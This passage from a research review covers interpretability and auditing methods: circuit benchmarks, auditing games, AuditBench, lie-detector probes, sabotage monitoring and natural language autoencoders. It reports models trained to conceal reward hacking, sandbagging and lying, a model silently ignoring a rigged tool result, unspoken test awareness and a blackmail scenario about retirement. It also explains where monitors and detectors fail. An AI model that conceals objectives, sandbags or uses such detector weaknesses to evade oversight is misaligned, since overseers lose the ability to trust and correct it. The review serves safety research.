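The way Gupta and colleagues made the networks may also have affected the ranking. The gradients were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks to perfect scores. Small gradients would handicap plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which both rely on them. Gupta and colleagues call their networks a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on them won't work on large models either. This doesn't follow if the method fails because of gradients that ordinary training wouldn't produce.

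### A shared benchmark

In *MIB*, the researchers trained one more network with a known two-names circuit, and also tested the methods on ordinary models. For the known circuit they report AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. For the ordinary models they measure faithfulness:

*f* = (*m* of circuit − *m* of empty circuit) ÷ (*m* of full model − *m* of empty circuit)

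where *m* is the logit difference. If *f* is 1, the circuit behaves like the full model. They compute *f* for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections and average its distance from 1, so the best score is 0. The table shows results for the two-names task.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) | Llama-3.1 8B (distance) |
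|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs blended | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, activations blended | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

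The two kinds of score rank the methods differently. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, recovered the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG, but its circuits on Llama were less faithful than random ones. Patching every connection gave the most faithful circuits on GPT-2 but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than chance. The researchers suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many.

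A single network is weak evidence about which methods find true circuits. Random rankings should average 0.5 but scored 0.44 over three random seeds, which suggests that small differences in the first column mean little. Still, the disagreement shows that a method can score well on faithfulness without recovering the right connections.

The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can locate, inside an activation, an intermediate value of a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For that position, interventions on Gemma-2-2B using directions trained with DAS gave the predicted answer 77 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63 per cent for selected neurons, 51 per cent for selected SAE features and 44 per cent for the whole activation. SAE features were no better than neurons on the other tasks either. DAS had an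 advantage because it is the only one of these methods that uses the proposed algorithm to learn its directions.

Here, however, nobody knows the true answer. For two-digit addition, the proposed step was carrying the one, and every method did poorly at finding it. The researchers acknowledge that the models may not represent a carried digit at all. A low score can mean either that the method missed the step or that the step isn't there.

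A high score can also be ambiguous. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to beat the benchmark's first results. In the circuit track, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well. In the other track, non-linear methods improved results substantially. Those methods may have found representations that linear methods miss, but Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible map can also compute the answer on its own.

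### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden trait into a language model and another group, which doesn't know the trait, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training rewards its responses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique from this work has the model write the user's next message, because it may reveal in that role what it conceals as the assistant. Another has it continue raw text without any chat format.

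Three of the four teams succeeded, but four attempts are too few for a precise estimate of how often audits succeed. Even if we treat the teams as independent and equally equipped, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The game also involved only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so we can't use it to estimate how often auditors would report an objective in a model that has none.

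A second game involved sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The auditors could not identify the sandbagging models through conversation alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives no detection rates, because the game had only ten model organisms and one team of auditors, who could not play again once they knew the answers. SAEs and probes showed promise afterwards, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, so they caution that this is not strong evidence that the auditors would have won the game with these tools.

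### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer from earlier attempts, so researchers can use them to estimate how often an audit succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who seem to be Anthropic researchers.

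They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) showed the model good responses, while KTO also penalised confessions.

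The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
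| Raw text continuation, with many prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with many prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools uses the model's internals. The other four internal tools were a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's activation as if it were the last layer's) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations). Together, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and then by SFT. They changed it by less than one percentage point on models trained on transcripts and then by SFT, and lowered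 it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on KTO models.

The one gain may be partly due to tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and six of these were among the 14 models in the group that showed the gain. The other six, though, were in the SFT transcript group, where success hardly changed.

Some of the failures came from how the agent used the tools. For one model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty misled the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. In the best case for SAEs, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, against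 1 of 16 with chat alone. Other tools did better on the same model, with the agent succeeding in 14 audits using activation oracles and in 15 by forcing the first words of the reply.

These percentages measure misses but not false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. The researchers also did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent could report a real quirk and get no credit for it. To estimate a false-alarm rate, they would have to include models without planted behaviours and allow the agent to report nothing.

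*Pando* (2026) describes a way to measure what internal tools reveal beyond what better questioning would have. Its models use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely, and some not at all. When explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method. For models that gave false explanations or none, *Pando* singles out gradient-based attribution. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model explains itself truthfully can't tell in advance which result applies.

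### Deception and the problem of labels

An investigator can tell by reading a model's replies whether it flatters users. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends, and a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception, using activations from contrasting pairs of prompts. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2 per cent.

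Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of deceptive responses but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones, only about 0.9 per cent of the responses it flags will be deceptive.

These rates also depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack the examples they need. The paper concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with the model's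 beliefs about its listener.

Role-play makes it harder to label deception. Several groups, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, have used a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives an insider tip, and may lie about it to its boss. Smith and colleagues question whether the model is deceiving anyone or just playing the part. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent lying to the President and added descriptions of its own posture and voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who most likely wrote prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher.

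A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon that identity. By contrast, one request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK roles. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was wrong but not a lie.

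*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a common labelling rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The rule assumes the instruction changed only what the model said. The researchers also score their probes on other types of lie, to check whether a probe detects lying in general or only the type it was trained on.

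Smith and colleagues explain that standard fine-tuning changes what a model does, and that a model trained to lie may come to believe the falsehood or may learn to repeat it without believing it. To find out which happened, researchers still need the same methods they would use on any other model.

### Lie detectors on models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The team therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

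One model with a known answer treats the user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes in its reasoning that it should use the feminine form, and answers "je suis allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the gender but should deny it, and then denies it. The researchers checked that the assumed gender also affected tasks outside the training data. They measured false alarms with control questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age.

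They tested four detectors, the last of which they developed themselves. The first is a language model that reads the written reasoning. The second asks unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and classifies the probabilities of the replies. The third is the kind of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed. The fourth is a probe trained on activations after the model is asked whether it lied.

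For comparison, they also prompted 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. They then compared the detectors' performance on prompted and trained lies using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where guessing scores 0.5.

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies of the organisms' base models. On the trained lies, the two older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the new probe fell to 0.65. A score of 0.65 could mean that a detector catches 65 per cent of lies but flags 35 per cent of honest answers.

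The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this score overstates how well it would work elsewhere. The researchers confirmed that a model was lying by reading its reasoning, so they selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though a detector could still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

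*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares how eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception perform on replies from models playing characters with false beliefs. The probes differ mainly in their training data, and some that their developers call deception probes were in effect trained to detect lies. The paper's subtitle, "Role-Play Failures and Spurious Correlations", summarizes the outcome.

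*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more positive results. The researchers trained probes for falsehood on up to 152,980 examples and used them to monitor AI agents for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than any of three alternatives: a separate model (Kimi K3) reading the text, the agent monitoring itself, and the agent's own report. Choosing the best of four probe designs favours the probes, but on the larger models the designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, except when Kimi K3 was the monitored agent, where they ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. The probes' lead over the text monitors was smaller when measured by AUROC on a set of sabotage tasks, and the probes were ahead on only two of the three largest models.

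These results are consistent with those of Cooney and colleagues. Sabotage consists of actions, so a probe can help catch it even if the probe responds to something that merely accompanies lying. Cooney and colleagues tested the harder claim that a detector can reveal whether a model believes what it says.

### From planted traits to natural ones

Researchers measure error rates on planted traits to estimate how a method would do on traits that nobody planted. In one respect, planted traits are easier to find. Researchers usually plant a trait by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this affects activations even on unrelated text. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and translated the difference into words. An agent given this information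 identified the purpose of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only talk to the model. This worked across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers expect ordinary training on varied data to leave much weaker traces.

Planting a trait can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares organisms that show the planted behaviour equally often but differ in how much the training damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The original models had kept 85.7 per cent of the base model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7 per cent of its score for how natural the reasoning looked. Retraining significantly improved both scores, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat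 quality recovered most.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from another suite, where the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge. The training methods also differed in other ways, so damage may not fully explain these correlations. But if a tool fails to detect a planted trait, the training may have damaged the model in a way that hides the trait from it.

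The two papers also give conflicting advice. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without checking its effects, because in some organisms it reduced chat quality and made the reasoning look less natural. They recommend DPO, followed by moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W* original + *q* × *W* trained

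A smaller *q* keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to check both.

Results often don't carry over even from one kind of artificial case to another. AuditBench's internal tools helped on one of its four groups of models, and the older lie detectors' scores fell from over 0.8 on prompted lies to about 0.5 on trained ones. We should therefore not assume that an error rate measured on artificial cases holds for natural traits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. It proposes testing tools on natural behaviours by measuring how much they improve an agent's predictions of what a model will do. Researchers can check those predictions by running the model, so they don't need to plant a behaviour first.

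*Telling FIBS* tests probes on behaviour that the researchers did not plant. Models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive political questions, and the researchers report that their probes can classify such falsehoods in six models. This is some evidence that a probe can work outside planted cases. But a model may have learned the official position as a fixed response, or may have come to believe it, so calling these answers lies raises the same labelling problem that Smith and colleagues describe.

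## How are explanations in plain language checked?

Several of the tools in these audits describe a model's internals in text. An SAE feature comes with a label, and an activation oracle answers questions about activations. These descriptions are predictions, and they can be wrong even when they are fluent. To check one, a researcher needs a test that it would fail if it were wrong.

### Labels for neurons and features

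In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2. One language model reads texts on which a neuron is very active and writes a short label. Another model, given only the label, predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of other texts. The label's score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations. Researchers later applied the same procedure to SAE features.

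Later detection tests check only whether an explanation predicts which texts activate the feature. Scores of this general kind hardly distinguished trained networks from random ones.

A label can do well on either test even if it names something that only correlates with what the feature responds to. In an invented example, a feature is active on customer complaints, but its label is "mentions a refund". Of 50 texts that activate the feature, 45 mention a refund, compared with one of 50 random texts that don't activate it. The label therefore sorts 94 of the 100 texts correctly. Random texts rarely mention refunds, so testing on them can't show whether the feature responds to refunds or to complaints. Testing on refund policies and complaints about rude staff would show this, because the label would nearly always be wrong on those texts. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues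 pointed out this limitation themselves.

These scores also don't measure what a feature does to the output, as Chanin showed using an SAE with shuffled directions, and harder test texts would not change that.

### From an activation to a description and back

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a new description for each activation instead of choosing from a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to study:

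1. They run the original model on a text and save the activation *h* at one token and one layer, rescaled to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the model, gets a fixed prompt asking for a description. The researchers insert the activation into this prompt where the embedding of a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the chosen layer, reads only the description and outputs a vector *ĥ*, its estimate of the activation.
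4. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns to reduce the same distance by ordinary regression.

A fresh copy of the model can't do either job, so the researchers used a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts that broke off at a random point and asked it to summarise what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries.

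The warm start and the penalty matter because the reward doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether readable descriptions contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

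They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has a squared error of 0.50 and the NLA has one of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

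FVE compares vectors, so it doesn't check whether the statements in a description are true. It also doesn't reliably rank NLAs by how informative their descriptions are. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller models, but did best on four of five tests of whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions. The three models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

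### How much of the description is false?

Researchers can check an explanation's claims about the input text by reading that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the explanations and compare them with the input text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly constant during training.

The errors were mostly in the details. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

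Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text before the activation contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. One text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description conveyed that the sentence gave somebody's real name, but it got the name wrong, offering "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

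A claim counts as unsupported in these percentages if the preceding text doesn't state or imply it. That could include a correct statement about the word the model is going to write next, so the percentages are not the share of false claims about the model. The descriptions also contain a lot of real information. When another model saw only a description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, it succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time.

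Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. The two groups used different models and counted different things, so both may be right. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect it would, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this trend was noisy.

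The reward can also fail to credit a true and informative description. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions and average to zero. The reconstructor's best expected squared error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for it.

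Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for helping to recover the activation from a noisy copy. Knowing that the activation is horizontal does help with this task. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but its reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

### Is the verbaliser just rewriting the text?

An activation contains information about nearby words, and a verbaliser could recover those words and then comment on them as any reader might. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to methods that put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their verbaliser can't reproduce the whole input, because its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the texts they trained on are longer. It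 sometimes quotes sentences from the input.

A better test uses something that the model represents but the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* applies NLAs to 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs, trained only on the original models, named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbaliser the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of their models.

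The secret word never appears, so it can't be copied, but a good guesser could sometimes work it out from the hints. Narrow fine-tuning of this kind also leaves unusually readable traces in activations, so these rates may be higher than we should expect for a secret that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

### Four cases and how the researchers corroborated them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis and look for support from a different method. They first returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the second line began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

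Δ = *ĥ*(edited description) − *ĥ*(original description)

They then steered the model with Δ only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones.

Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", Δ might also just make that word more likely.

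A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

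In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Descriptions from four more conversations, in which the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, also mentioned the right language early and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

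The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search could have found none, so this result is good evidence for the hypothesis. Retraining without those examples would show more directly whether they caused the fault.

In the last of these cases, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool on a problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't think it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91"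 were active on the original problem, and that this earlier answer had a stronger influence than the tool's result.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can single out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to locate the activation, the reconstructor does just as well without the second claim. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector.

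Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev concluded that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

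The deletion experiment doesn't resolve this objection, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing. Deleting a false claim on a related topic also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the topic, whether or not the claim is true.

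The steering experiments are a better answer. If the activation at the line break had nothing to do with the coming rhyme, steering with the rabbit-to-mouse difference would probably not have changed the ending to "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they attribute the evidence to the steering, not to the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a wrong description that picked out the same region of activation space. They seem to be right, which means each claim about what an activation does needs its own experiment, however high the reconstruction score.

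Šekrst and Geld propose editing the part of a description that states the activation's role, then running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the edit implies.

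An explanation can be worded too strongly even when the intervention succeeds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the reward experiment as evidence of the model's "latent belief" about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering vector may act like a line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The experiment shows that information about the reward affects the choice, but a representation of the instructions would have the same effect as a belief. This difference hardly matters for predicting which number the model will give, but it matters much more for determining whether a model believes that somebody is testing it.

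### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair, and the developers watch whether it blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

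Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if a grading model found awareness in any description.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with Claude. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more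 realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several differences were within the noise.

These percentages are useful only for comparison. A response is flagged if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand at random would flag about 5 per cent of responses. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

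Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but argue that it could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The rewritten prompts don't rule this out, because one of them turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty request from someone in a laboratory, which changed the format as well as the realism. Researchers could separate format from realism by including exam questions pasted in by real users and tests that look like casual messages.

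The steering result is more specific, because the researchers derived the steering vector from prompts that did or didn't state that the model was being tested. It shows that the verbaliser can report this content when they add it to the activations, but not that the content was already there.

### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues had designed. The audited model, a version of Haiku 3.5, favours whatever it expects the system that scores its answers to reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and conceals this. The agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in under 3 per cent without one. SAEs didn't reliably help.

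This is an improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The comparison also favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for bias in the scoring system. An auditor facing an unknown model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and the scoring system did not appear in explanations from an NLA at a later layer. Second, the researchers extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which had received too little credit under the older rules. That change is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

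NLAs mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already seen to the underlying cause. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained documents describing the biases, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### Does a description improve predictions?

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) proposes and runs a test of whether tools help an agent predict behaviours that nobody planted. Three of its four authors also worked on the NLA paper.

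In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrongly described "max" as the upper limit of the output in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled it.

The researchers collected thousands of such experiments by running models on real users' prompts and having an agent flag unexpected behaviour and test edits to the prompt. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was no more than 15 points. The false claims were also plausible, because the agent had chosen to test those edits.

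A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with one of three tools (an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE). None of the tools improved its predictions. For Gemma, with 1,294 claims, the tools changed the agent's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Another model optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, again without any gain.

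The tools changed individual answers, but their helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. Some outputs revealed a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised, while others misled the agent. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed. For claims where the edit mattered, however, they stated in only 0.6 per cent of cases that one caused the other. So in this setting, the descriptions seldom contained the kind of claim that Šekrst and Geld want researchers to test.

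These results don't show that NLAs are useless for hidden behaviour. The causes in this study were all features of the prompt, which the agent could already read, so the tools had less to add than they would for a planted secret. The agent also couldn't use the tools to intervene, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was meant to predict.

### Could someone have guessed the causes?

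Researchers often defend tools like NLAs as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. The same August paper examines this defence using four published NLA cases. Three are the rhyme, the language switching and the ignored tool result. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 kept reaching the right answer to a problem in its working, such as 24, but answering 48. The reported cause was that it had memorised a wrong answer to the problem during training.

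The researchers described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. Neither model had access to Opus 4.6's internals, and both had finished training before the NLA paper appeared. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess and how often it was among the first three.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
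|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignored tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Rhyme planning | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

People could evidently think of these causes without access to the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they had suspected memorisation in the fourth case before they used an NLA.

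The comparison probably makes guessing look somewhat easier than it was. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them in the wording. The older models may also have learned about rhyme planning from the 2025 paper by Lindsey and colleagues. A list of five guesses also doesn't show which one is right. An NLA could still save time by pointing to one of them, but it didn't help with the predictions about edited prompts, which tested that kind of choice.

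### Agents that explain circuits

Language models can also plan and run the tests. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 of the small networks that Gupta and colleagues had built with known circuits. They told each agent which components were in the circuit and showed it five examples of inputs and outputs. The agents had to work out what each of the 163 components did and what task each circuit performed.

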